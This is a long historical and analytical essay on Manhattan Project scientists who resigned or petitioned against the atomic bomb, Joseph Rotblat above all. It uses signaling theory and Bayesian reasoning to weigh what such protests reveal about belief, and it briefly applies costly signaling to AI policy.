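# Scientists who quit or petitioned against weapons they believed dangerous

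## The atomic bomb project and the three protests of 1944 and 1945

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, with British help, during the Second World War. It cost about $2 billion and led to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Most of its scientists stayed until the bombs were ready, but a few objected. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left at the end of 1944. In June 1945, seven scientists in Chicago wrote a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan. In July, the physicist Leo Szilard gathered signatures for a petition to President Harry Truman.

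These protests look like clear evidence that the scientists who took part thought the bomb was dangerous. The strength of that evidence depends on what they knew and were free to say at the time, and on what kind of danger they had in mind.

### Why the scientists joined, and where they worked

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, which releases a great deal of energy. A bomb now seemed possible, and Germany seemed to have the lead. According to the US Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, many of those who first warned the American government, among them Albert Einstein, Enrico Fermi and Szilard, had only recently left Europe and felt the Nazi threat acutely. Szilard wrote the letter that Einstein signed and sent to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939. Many years later, in Physics Today's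 *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat explained the reasoning that only the threat of immediate retaliation could keep Hitler from using a bomb if he got one. A scientist could therefore dislike the weapon and still join the project for defensive reasons.

Three of the project's sites matter here. Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico directed by J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed and assembled the bombs. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, or Met Lab, researched reactors and plutonium under the physicist Arthur Compton. Fermi's team there achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and took years to produce enough for one bomb.

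*Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how the sites were working at very different speeds by 1944. Los Alamos was rushing. Richard Feynman, who worked there, told the BBC near the end of his life that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. The Chicago staff had solved most of their main problems and had begun to discuss what atomic energy would mean after the war. Two of the three protests came out of Chicago. The scientists there may have had stronger convictions, but people with time to think and colleagues to talk to are also more likely to put their objections in writing.

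### What the staff could know and say

Roosevelt's March 1942 authorisation came with a demand for "absolute secrecy". Officials took this as a mandate to hide even the project's existence, according to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge, enforced this secrecy chiefly through compartmentalisation, under which each worker learned only what the job required. Every worker, scientist or labourer, signed a pledge of silence, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Badge colours showed how much each person was allowed to know, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

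Many workers did not know they were making a bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), this left a fairly small group at any given site who knew enough to consider signing a petition against its use.

Los Alamos allowed its scientists freer discussion among themselves but restricted their contact with the outside more tightly. Oppenheimer won a weekly colloquium where scientific staff could discuss the weapon as a whole, but Groves still forbade talk there of engineering details at the Met Lab or Oak Ridge. From December 1943, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, censors read all personal mail, and until the autumn of 1944 residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies. In Chicago the Army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes. Byers writes that they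 got round the order by scheduling meetings in a small room with a large anteroom, where those waiting could hold their own discussion. One of them, the physicist John Simpson, later recalled not knowing that senior colleagues were already considering the same questions in depth.

The secrecy was far from perfect. The project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations (Federation of American Scientists, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, 2014), and two Los Alamos scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately passed design information to the Soviet Union. But scientists who wanted to object lawfully had few choices. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which set out the Chicago objections in sixteen pages, carried a stamp that invoked the Espionage Act and forbade anyone to reveal the contents to an unauthorised person. A letter to a newspaper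 would have invited prosecution. The lack of public protest before Hiroshima is therefore very weak evidence about what the scientists thought. Almost no one outside the project knew of the protests that did take place, which later readers know of through archives and memoirs.

### Who advised on the use of the bomb

In early May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, set up a committee with Truman's approval to recommend how to use the bomb and what to do about atomic energy after the war. He called it the Interim Committee. It met eight times from 9 May, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, with Stimson as chairman and his assistant George Harrison as alternate. The other members were:

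- Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office
- James Conant, president of Harvard
- Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Arthur Compton's brother
- Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy
- William Clayton, Assistant Secretary of State
- James Byrnes, Truman's representative and soon to be Secretary of State

Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, all leaders of the project, advised the Interim Committee as its Scientific Panel. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the panel was supposed to connect the laboratories with the policymakers. Many at the Met Lab felt that it did not, and their dissatisfaction led to the Chicago report. Lawrence had suggested on 31 May that a demonstration of the bomb's power before any attack on a city might persuade Japan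 to surrender, but the committee decided against it.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late November 1944 | An Allied intelligence mission, Alsos, finds strong evidence at Strasbourg that the German programme has not got beyond research |
| 24 December 1944 | Rotblat sails for Britain |
| April 1945 | The Allies capture most of Germany's uranium |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
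| 31 May and 1 June 1945 | The Interim Committee meets and favours using the bomb on Japan without warning |
| 11 June 1945 | Seven Met Lab scientists complete the Franck Report |
| 16 July 1945 | The Army tests the first bomb, in the New Mexico desert (the Trinity test) |
| 17 July 1945 | Date of the final Szilard petition |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

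The Allies gradually became confident that Germany would not build an atomic bomb, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no significant progress. Stimson told members of Congress in February 1944 that "we are probably in a race with the enemy", but by June he was speaking of the race in the past tense. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of Alsos, concluded in late November 1944 that there was no German bomb. Groves was not convinced until spring 1945, when the Allies had captured the German material and scientists.

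The people who protested may not have been working from the same information. Rotblat believed by the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Franck and colleagues, writing in Chicago the following June, said they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the European war. Compartmentalisation could easily explain the difference, and if it does, nobody should blame the Chicago scientists for waiting until summer. But the claim also suited them, because they had helped to build the weapon whose use they now opposed, and a fear that lasted until May made the two easier to reconcile.

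### Exit, report and petition

People who object to what their organisation does can leave, which is called exit, or stay and object through a private argument, a report or a petition, which is called voice. The three protests include both.

Rotblat protested by leaving Los Alamos. He asked to go once he had concluded that Germany had abandoned its bomb. He recalled in *Rotblat Account* that the laboratory's intelligence chief insisted he tell nobody why.

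The Franck Report was a protest made through official channels. James Franck, a refugee from Germany and a Nobel laureate, chaired a committee of seven at the Met Lab that argued for demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area. He took the report to Washington himself on 12 June and left it with one of Stimson's assistants, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

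Szilard and 69 others at the Met Lab signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first been told the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. Groves insisted that the petition go up the chain of command.

The three protests left different kinds of evidence about the scientists' reasons. When Rotblat left the project, his colleagues heard a cover story about his wife in Poland, and his reasons became known later from his own account. The Franck committee produced a long argument signed by seven people. Seventy people signed the petition, which was about a page long and which most of them had not written. Their signatures show that they were willing to endorse the wording, but are a poorer guide to which part of it persuaded them.

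### Three things that "dangerous" can mean

Calling a weapon dangerous can mean that it threatens civilisation, that a particular use of it would be wrong, such as dropping it on a city without warning, or that it will start an arms race. People treat these beliefs as one because the same person often holds all three, but in 1945 some scientists held only one or two of them.

Edward Teller, a Los Alamos physicist, is the clearest case of a scientist whose deep concern about the threat to civilisation led him away from the protest. Szilard had asked him to join the petition, and Teller refused in a letter of 2 July that Wellerstein summarises. Teller wanted the public to learn the facts because they "might convince everybody that the next war would be fatal", and he added that for this purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing".

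People who expected an arms race also disagreed about what to do with the bomb and whether to protest. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who advised at Los Alamos, foresaw such a race in 1944 and argued for international openness to Roosevelt and Winston Churchill. But when Einstein suggested that they alert leading scientists abroad themselves, Byers reports, Bohr thought that they should keep to the security rules. Most of those at the Interim Committee's meeting of 31 May 1945 conceded that the American monopoly could not last long, according to the Department of Energy, but the group still recommended an attack without warning.

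The protesters based their arguments on different beliefs. Franck and colleagues mainly warned of an arms race, and would have allowed the bomb's use on Japan after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved. Szilard (1945), in *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, said his petition rested on "purely moral considerations", which suggests that he thought using the bomb would be wrong. But in the text that people signed, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) also warned that cities everywhere would face "sudden annihilation" if rival powers held such weapons without control. Signers could have been moved by either concern. Rotblat said he asked to leave because the German threat had gone, which by itself implies none of the three beliefs, although he had other worries too.

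### Sincerity and accuracy

An act can be good evidence that a person sincerely holds a belief without being evidence that the belief is true.

In June 1942, early in the project, Arthur Compton wrote to Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein, writing on Restricted Data, judges that the fear appears genuine, but notes that Compton had no intelligence about German work to base it on and that it served his goal of speeding up the American programme. Around the same time, the Germans were deciding that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare. Compton was probably sincere, even though he was wrong and had an interest in being believed.

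The Franck committee guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. This was a good forecast, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. But its accuracy adds little evidence that the committee's members were sincere. People can make correct predictions for tactical reasons, and the industrialists who met the Interim Committee had estimated the American lead in production at three to ten years without joining any protest.

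To infer what a scientist believed from a resignation, report or petition, an observer has to work out which belief the act fits and how likely the scientist would have been to do the same thing without holding it. No resignation could settle how dangerous the bomb really was.

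## When quitting or signing is evidence of what someone believes

Outsiders who hear of a resignation, like employers who read job applications, want to know something about a person that they cannot see, and the person may gain by misleading them. The economist Michael Spence used hiring to work out when an act can reveal such hidden information. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), he argued that a degree helps an employer tell good applicants from bad ones only if it is easier for the good ones to get. Otherwise all applicants make the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it.

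### A price that only the sincere would pay

In Spence's example, Group I workers are worth 1 to an employer and Group II workers are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2. The employer cannot see which group a worker belongs to, but pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Workers gain nothing from education short of the threshold or beyond it, so each chooses either y* or no education. A Group I worker would net 2 − y* with education and 1 without it, and so chooses none if y* is more than 1. A Group II worker would net 2 − y*/2 with education and 1 without it, and so chooses y* if y* is less than 2. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, the employer can therefore infer workers' productivity from their education, even though the education in the example teaches nothing useful.

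Resignation works in a similar way, although here it is easier to let the cost be the same for everyone and the benefit differ. Suppose that leaving costs c in lost pay, lost colleagues and unfinished work. It brings a sincere objector a benefit s, which might include a clear conscience and the freedom to speak. It brings somebody who does not object a benefit i, such as attention or a better job. Leaving separates the two only when

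i < c ≤ s.

A person without the objection stays if c is greater than i, and the objector quits if c is no greater than s. Spence's condition has the same form, with i = 1 and s = 2.

Suppose leaving costs three years' pay, and is worth four years' pay to the objector and one to the other person. Only the objector leaves. If a rival firm offers each of them a job that adds four years' pay to the value of leaving, then leaving is worth eight to the objector and five to the other, so both leave. Each still gives up three years' pay, but an observer learns nothing from either departure because both types would accept that cost. If there is no rival offer and leaving costs six years' pay, neither leaves, and the observer learns nothing from their staying.

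Outsiders usually know more about what a person gave up than about what an insincere person could have gained by doing the same. When somebody leaves an AI company and forfeits shares, the shares have a price, but the person's other options may be private. The size of the sacrifice matters only because a bigger one is more likely to exceed whatever an insincere person could have gained. In Spence's example, an education threshold of 1.1 sorts the workers just as well as one of 1.9, but the higher threshold leaves the more productive group with a net 1.05 instead of 1.45.

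Spence's signaling costs include psychic costs as well as money and time, and he notes that people can send a signal without thinking of it as one. A physicist who leaves friends in the middle of a war therefore gives up something that no salary record shows, while one who hates living behind a fence in the desert gives up less than the record suggests. Spence also points out that the same attribute may signal one ability and not another, since signaling costs have to vary with the ability in question. Resignations have a similar limitation. A scientist who thinks it wrong to bomb a city without warning and one who fears an arms race may find it equally hard to stay, so leaving would not show which belief led to the decision.

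In Spence's model, the employer hires year after year, learns how productive the graduates are and corrects any mistaken idea of what a degree shows. But people who judge resignations seldom find out who was sincere, so their guesses about s and i can stay wrong indefinitely.

### What a free statement can show

Scientists who sign a letter or petition often give up little by doing so. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, works out how much a listener can learn from a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make. Suppose an expert knows how dangerous a weapon is, and a listener wants to take precautions that match the danger. If the expert wants the same precautions, the expert can state the exact danger and the listener can believe it. If the expert wants even slightly more precaution than the listener does, the expert has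 a reason to exaggerate, and the listener can no longer believe exact figures.

An expert can still make rough statements credibly. If b is 0.1, the expert can credibly say whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The listener takes precautions of 0.15 after hearing "below" and 0.65 after hearing "above", the middle of each range. An expert who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, halfway between the two, and so has no preference. Experts who know of a smaller danger do better by saying "below", and those who know of a larger one do better by saying "above", so none of them has a reason to lie. Once b reaches 0.25, there is no such dividing line, and the listener should ignore the expert.

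An official who thinks petitioning scientists want somewhat more caution than he does can therefore still learn from them that a danger is high, though he should not adopt their figures. If he thinks they would object whatever the facts were, he can learn nothing from them. This model concerns what the speaker knows about the world. A listener who doubts whether the speaker cares at all needs some reason to think an indifferent person would have kept quiet, such as the risk of losing a job or a security clearance, so the same sentence may be weak evidence of concern in a newspaper and strong evidence inside a secret laboratory.

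Non-binding statements also influence other people. Kessler (2017), in *Announcements of Support and Public Good Provision*, ran a large field experiment in workplace fundraising campaigns. Giving employees an easy way to announce their support for a charity raised donations by $865 per campaign, or 16 per cent of average giving. If signatures work like this, a long list of names attracts more names, and the hundredth signature is weaker evidence of its signer's beliefs than the first.

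### Threats to resign and costs that come later

Political scientists have a similar problem with governments that threaten war. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished between sinking costs and tying hands. Mobilising troops sinks a cost, because the money is gone whatever happens next. A public threat ties a government's hands, because its citizens will punish it if it backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that bluffing happens in some real cases and left the reason unexplained.

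A scientist who resigns gives up the job whether or not the resignation changes anything. One who tells colleagues "I shall resign unless this changes" loses nothing if the director gives way, but loses some reputation if the director refuses and the scientist stays. A threat that only the director hears is much weaker evidence of belief, because colleagues won't know if the scientist backs down.

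Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, identified two more kinds of cost, based on when the signaller bears the cost and whether it depends on what happens later. Installment costs are fixed costs that come in the future, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs come at the start, but the signaller can offset them by keeping the promise or carrying out the threat. A government that builds bomb shelters, for instance, has made a later war less costly to fight. Real acts usually involve several kinds of cost. A physicist who leaves secret work loses a salary at once and may also bear an installment cost if related jobs stay closed for years. If the physicist leaves to campaign, success may restore some of the lost standing, which makes that part of the cost reducible.

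### Ten thousand employees

People do not fall neatly into two types, so an observer has to work with probabilities. In a hypothetical organisation of 10,000 people, 20% believe that their work is dangerous. In one year, 2% of the believers leave and 0.2% of the others do. That is 40 of the 2,000 believers and 16 of the 8,000 others, so about 71% of those who leave are believers. An observer who knew nothing else about an employee should therefore raise the probability that the employee is a believer from 20% to about 71% on learning that the employee has left.

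Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Believers are ten times as likely to leave as the others, so the likelihood ratio is 10. Multiplying 0.25 by 10 gives odds of 2.5 to 1, or a 71% chance.

Now suppose that 1% of the others would leave anyway, because they have found a better job or because their shares have vested and now belong to them outright. Eighty of the others then leave alongside the same 40 believers. The likelihood ratio falls to 2, and a departure raises the observer's estimate that the person is a believer to only 33%.

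In the first case 9,944 people stay, and 1,960 of them are believers, so learning that an employee stayed should lower the observer's estimate that the employee is a believer from 20% to 19.7%. Almost every worried employee stays, so an observer who took staying as a sign of confidence would be wrong about 1,960 people.

Petitions provide different evidence from departures because more people sign than leave. If, again as an illustration, half of the believers and a quarter of the others sign, the likelihood ratio is 2. A signature is then as strong evidence as a departure in the second case, and raises the estimate to 33%. A refusal lowers it to 14%, a much bigger change than staying produces. But the refusal figure applies only to people who had the chance to sign, and in a secret project many did not.

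The hardest number to find is the rate at which people without the belief would do the same thing. If an organisation loses 10% of its staff every year for ordinary reasons, and worry drives out another 2% of the believers, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, so a departure alone raises the probability that someone holds the belief from 20% to just 23%. Rarer kinds of departure, such as leaving a few weeks before shares vest or moving to a much worse-paid job, can be stronger evidence. An observer should also avoid counting friends who leave together as separate pieces of evidence, since some may be following the others.

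### Leaving, objecting and staying loyal

The economist Albert Hirschman studied leaving and objecting together in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He described loyalty as the attachment that keeps members of a declining organisation from leaving long enough to try objecting. Their objections also carry more weight when they could leave, because managers pay more attention to people who might go.

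But protest can weaken when people actually leave. Hirschman had wondered why Nigeria's railways ran so badly even though lorries were taking their customers. He thought the customers who minded most, and would have complained loudest, were the first to switch. The railways lost these critics, and public money made up for the lost fares.

In the illustration, losing 40 of the 2,000 worried employees hardly changes the balance of opinion. But perhaps only 100 of those 2,000 would ever organise a petition. If all 40 came from that group, the organisation has lost two fifths of its potential organisers, and an observer who sees no petition the following year could easily conclude, wrongly, that the remaining employees are content.

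Hirschman also considered harms that a member cannot escape by leaving. A physicist who quits a weapons laboratory, for example, still lives in a world with the weapon. Such a person may stay for fear that things will get worse without him, or leave to fight the organisation from outside. Hirschman's examples included American officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War but did not resign. The administration let some of them become its recognised dissenters, which soothed their consciences and made their objections predictable enough to discount.

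Someone who cares about the danger and hopes to influence the project from inside gives up that influence by leaving, while an indifferent colleague gives up nothing comparable. The person who cares therefore loses more by leaving, but the separating condition in Spence's model requires the sincere to lose less. The people who leave may then be those who have lost hope of changing anything, while equally worried colleagues stay.

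### Mixed motives, hidden departures and mistaken beliefs

Many people who leave have more than one reason. Under the separating condition, the objector and the careerist are different people, but the same person can object to the work and also want a better job. If either reason would have been enough on its own, the objection is real, but leaving is poor evidence of it because the person would have left anyway.

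A signal also has to be seen. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos heard a false reason for his departure, so they could learn nothing about his beliefs from it. For someone who learns the facts later, however, secrecy can make a departure better evidence, because a person who expects no audience is not leaving to win approval, which removes one part of i. But later knowledge often comes from the person who left, and that account is weak evidence unless letters or official files support it.

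A sincere departure is stronger evidence of danger when the staff are better able to judge the danger. Suppose that 30% of staff would come to believe the work was dangerous if it was, and 20% would if it was not. At the leaving rates of the first case, 0.74% of all staff leave if the danger is real and 0.56% if it is not. The likelihood ratio for the danger is therefore about 1.3, compared with 10 for the leaver's belief in it. An observer who thought the danger 50% likely should raise that to 57% after a departure. If the staff judged better, so that 80% would believe the work was dangerous if it was and 5% if it was not, the ratio would be about 5.7. Staff judge better when they have more knowledge and access to information, and a leaver does not gain either by giving up more money.

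### Whether observers believe people who pay a price

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that people decide whose beliefs to adopt partly by watching for what he called credibility-enhancing displays, acts that someone who did not hold the belief would have reason to avoid. In his example, someone who says a mushroom is edible may be lying, but probably believes it if they also eat it.

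Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues tested this theory on solar panels in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (2018). Between 2012 and 2015, a campaign in Connecticut gave each participating town a volunteer ambassador who encouraged residents to install panels. About a third of the ambassadors installed panels through the programme themselves. In the paper's near-final draft, which covers 56 towns, towns whose ambassador had done so had about 19 more installations than the others (95% confidence interval 4 to 34).

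Keen ambassadors might both install panels and campaign harder. To isolate the effect of installing, the researchers used the suitability of each ambassador's home for solar panels, since the shape and shading of a roof should have nothing to do with enthusiasm. The estimate rose to about 27 installations, with an interval from 10 to 45. This is better evidence that installing itself made the difference. However, ambassadors with shady roofs seem to have persuaded fewer people, though they may have believed in solar power as firmly as anyone. If their neighbours were judging them by their roofs, they mistook an inability to install panels for a lack of belief. People could misjudge scientists in the same way when secrecy rules kept them from protesting openly.

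Three online experiments followed. In the first, 200 participants read an appeal from an ambassador who either had or had not installed solar panels, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to install them. The average was 5.06 when the ambassador had installed panels and 3.97 when the ambassador had not. Almost all of the difference was associated with how strongly participants thought the ambassador believed in the programme. In the second, 399 participants also read that they had accidentally overheard the ambassador speaking in confidence, either for or against solar power. The overheard remarks affected ratings far more than whether the ambassador had installed panels. Ambassadors who had installed panels but privately doubted them scored 2.46, and those who had not installed them but privately believed in them scored 4.89. The third, with 1,206 participants, found a smaller effect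 for four less common habits, including buying carbon offsets for flights.

People seem to judge someone's beliefs by what they sacrifice when they don't know what that person thinks in private, and to give the sacrifice much less weight once they do know, for example from an overheard remark. By the same reasoning, a private letter from 1945 should count for more than a signature on a petition, provided that the writer didn't expect strangers to read it. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, so few people writing from there could be sure their letters would stay private.

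Quek's experiments suggest that small sacrifices may not make a threat more believable. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about Country X, which threatens war over territory. Quek varied the kind of cost that X bore for its threat and set the size of that cost at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
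|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Except with reducible costs, a low cost was no more credible than no cost, and the small drops in credibility could be chance. Quek, following a conjecture of Fearon's, suggests that choosing a small cost when a larger one is available may reveal a lack of resolve. A scientist who signs a petition and keeps the job could look half-hearted for the same reason. High installment costs were not clearly more credible than no cost either, so people may discount sacrifices that are still to come. Comparisons between the kinds of cost are less reliable, because even the no-cost ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, which suggests that the wording of the scenarios affected the answers.

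Informative signals can also fail to persuade. In earlier games by Quek, from 2016, players he had assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative. But their opponents were equally likely to give way with or without it.

None of these experiments was about protest resignations or whistleblowers. The ambassadors wanted their neighbours to copy them, and Country X wanted its rival to back down. An employee who quits over a danger usually wants the public to believe a warning, and often has a former employer who disputes it. Nobody disputed the ambassador's motives in the solar experiments. *Practice what you preach* (Kraft-Todd and Rand, 2021) probably comes closest. It applies the theory to scientists who promote open science, since openness is a sacrifice for the individual researcher but benefits everyone. All of these studies measure whether observers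 give people credit for making a sacrifice, and observers' ratings cannot show whether those people are in fact more sincere.

### Costly signals in AI policy

*Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four kinds of cost to AI. In it, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then also on the board of OpenAI, examined how governments and companies can show their intentions credibly and judge those of others. Their examples were a public commitment to test models (tying hands), building test facilities (sunk costs), tracking how data centres use AI chips (installment costs), and investing in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect (reducible costs).

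The brief defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down or breaking a promise. That fits tied hands, but the sender of a sunk-cost signal bears the cost either way. Spence's problem also applies to the example of interpretable models, because a company may have commercial reasons to understand its own products whether or not it cares about safety, so i could exceed c. Quek's reducible costs are informative because the signaller recovers them only by following through.

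One of the three case studies deals with companies that release large language models. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner argued that Anthropic showed restraint by holding back its model, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product, and they classed the delay as an installment cost. But a company whose model was not ready, or that expected to earn little from it, would also have waited. The strength of the delay as evidence therefore depends on how ready Claude was and what Anthropic expected to gain by releasing it early. CSET acknowledges that companies may think about costs differently from governments and that some signals are unintentional.

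Daniels returned to the subject in December 2023 with *Costly signaling*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that former Met Lab scientists founded in 1945. He discussed President Joe Biden's executive order on AI and the importance of clear signals in AI policy. A public commitment constrains only people who would face consequences for breaking it, and Donald Trump, who had never made this one, revoked the order in January 2025.

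## Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat waited 40 years to explain publicly why he had left the bomb project. His article, *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in August 1985, when he was 76, and later versions of the story mostly follow it. The evidence for what he believed in 1944 is therefore as much this memoir as the departure itself. Rotblat wrote that he had left out "all extraneous personal elements", but warned that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant".

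### The story as Rotblat told it

Rotblat was working in Warsaw when, early in 1939, he found that a uranium nucleus gives off neutrons as it splits. This meant that a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. In the article, which The Independent later quoted, he compared his first reaction to someone "trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease". In April 1939 he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. His reluctance to work on a bomb weakened as he came to fear that German physicists would have the same idea. He accepted the work only for deterrence, and never envisaged the Allies using the bomb, "not even against the Germans".

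Rotblat described this period more fully to the historian Martin Sherwin in October 1989, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*. On a visit to Warsaw in August 1939, he showed his rough calculations to his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, and asked whether he should work on a bomb. Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with the idea and would not advise him either way, but said he would not do such work himself. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and that November Rotblat took his proposal to Chadwick. Finney (2007) writes in *Joseph Rotblat* that the measurements Rotblat and two assistants then made at Liverpool were critical in stimulating a serious bomb programme.

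Rotblat joined the British team at Los Alamos early in 1944. In March, while he was living there with the Chadwicks, General Groves came to dinner and remarked that the real purpose in making the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat vouched for the meaning of the remark but not its exact words. It appalled him because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day while tying down the German army. Niels Bohr, who used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news on his special radio, added to his unease by sometimes staying to talk about the arms race he foresaw between East and West.

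Meanwhile, the size of the American effort was convincing Rotblat that Germany was unlikely to build a bomb first, since even the United States, with its factories intact, needed so long. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up trying to build one, he asked to go home.

Chadwick took the request to Captain Peer de Silva, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos, who showed him a thick dossier on Rotblat. According to the dossier, Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to Poland and parachute into the Soviet-held part with the secrets of the bomb. His supposed contact was Elspeth Bobbs, a woman in Santa Fe. Rotblat had visited her with Chadwick's permission, for what he called a purely altruistic purpose, but the visits broke a security rule. Agents had supplied dates and places for conversations that never took place, and Rotblat could show that he had been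 elsewhere. De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless, but he still forbade Rotblat to tell anybody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Before leaving Los Alamos, Rotblat packed all his documents, including research notes and correspondence, in a box his assistant made for him. He spent a few days with the Chadwicks in Washington, and Chadwick helped him put the box on the train to New York. When Rotblat arrived a few hours later, the box was gone, and he never recovered it. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

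### How the story changed in the retelling

Rotblat told the story repeatedly over the next 20 years and always said he left because of news about Germany. The physicist and writer Jeremy Bernstein exchanged e-mails with him until a few days before Rotblat's death in August 2005. Bernstein reported in The New York Review of Books that Groves's remark had shocked Rotblat but was not the final reason he left. Rotblat decided to leave when Chadwick told him that Germany had no large-scale bomb project.

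The common story that Groves's remark drove Rotblat out is therefore wrong by Rotblat's own account. It also fits the dates badly, as Groves's biographer Stan Norris pointed out in a comment under Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012). Groves was at Los Alamos on 1 to 3 March and again on 25 to 29 March, and Norris thinks the remark more likely dates from the later visit. Rotblat kept working for about eight months after that.

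Rotblat's accounts also differed on what Groves said. In Rotblat's 1985 account, Groves called subduing the Soviets the real purpose of the bomb, but in 1989 Rotblat told Sherwin that Groves had called it one purpose. The first version has Groves admitting that the German threat was a pretext, while the second is a remark that many officers thinking about the post-war world might have made. According to Rotblat, Chadwick did not react. Rotblat thought he had perhaps mentioned the remark to one colleague, Martin Deutsch.

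Groves's testimony at the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance makes it believable that he made a remark like this. He said that within about two weeks of taking charge of the project, he had regarded Russia as the enemy and run the project on that basis. Wellerstein does not find the story implausible but thinks it is somewhat "too perfect". Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, has suggested that Groves may have been testing the loyalty of a foreigner he had just admitted. The historian Barton Bernstein, who doubted Rotblat's memory of the dinner, thought this interpretation responsible but was not ready to accept it.

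Sherwin also questioned the date of the news from Chadwick. Rotblat insisted he was certain it came in October 1944, a month or more before the Alsos mission found its evidence at Strasbourg. He may well have been right, because Chadwick headed the British mission and British intelligence had discounted the German programme long before Alsos did. Jeremy Bernstein presumed that the news came from Alsos by way of Groves, but that would leave barely a month for Rotblat's request to leave, the dossier, the farewells and the journey, so October seems more likely.

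Rotblat's certainty adds little, however. In the same interview he dated his arrival at Los Alamos to January 1944, but Norris reports that Groves's appointment book shows Rotblat being interviewed in Washington on 25 February, for at most a quarter of an hour, before he went on to New Mexico. Rotblat could therefore misdate an event by a month without noticing. The agreement between his accounts is impressive, but it is weak support because they all come from him, and he had already published his version.

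### The box of papers and the archive

After Rotblat's death, his papers went to the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge. Underwood (2013) reported in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* that some of them were "inconsistent with some aspects of his account", and considered how the contradictions could have arisen.

Rotblat recalled that a box holding all his documents vanished between Washington and New York. However, "a small group of papers survives" from his work at Los Alamos in 1944, according to the Churchill Archives Centre's *Nuclear physics and medical physics research, 1937*. He may have carried a few papers in his luggage, colleagues may have sent him copies later, or somebody may have returned part of what was in the box. In any of these cases, the box could still have been stolen, and only the word "all" would be an exaggeration. He may also have come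 to remember a smaller loss as a total one.

The lost box of papers has no direct bearing on why Rotblat left. But some people suspect that de Silva took it to keep the papers out of Soviet hands, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, and the loss helps readers see Rotblat as a man the Army punished for his conscience. It is also one of the few parts of his story that can be checked against documents, and his account of it does not match them. That is a reason for caution about his account of the dinner with Groves, which nobody can check in the same way.

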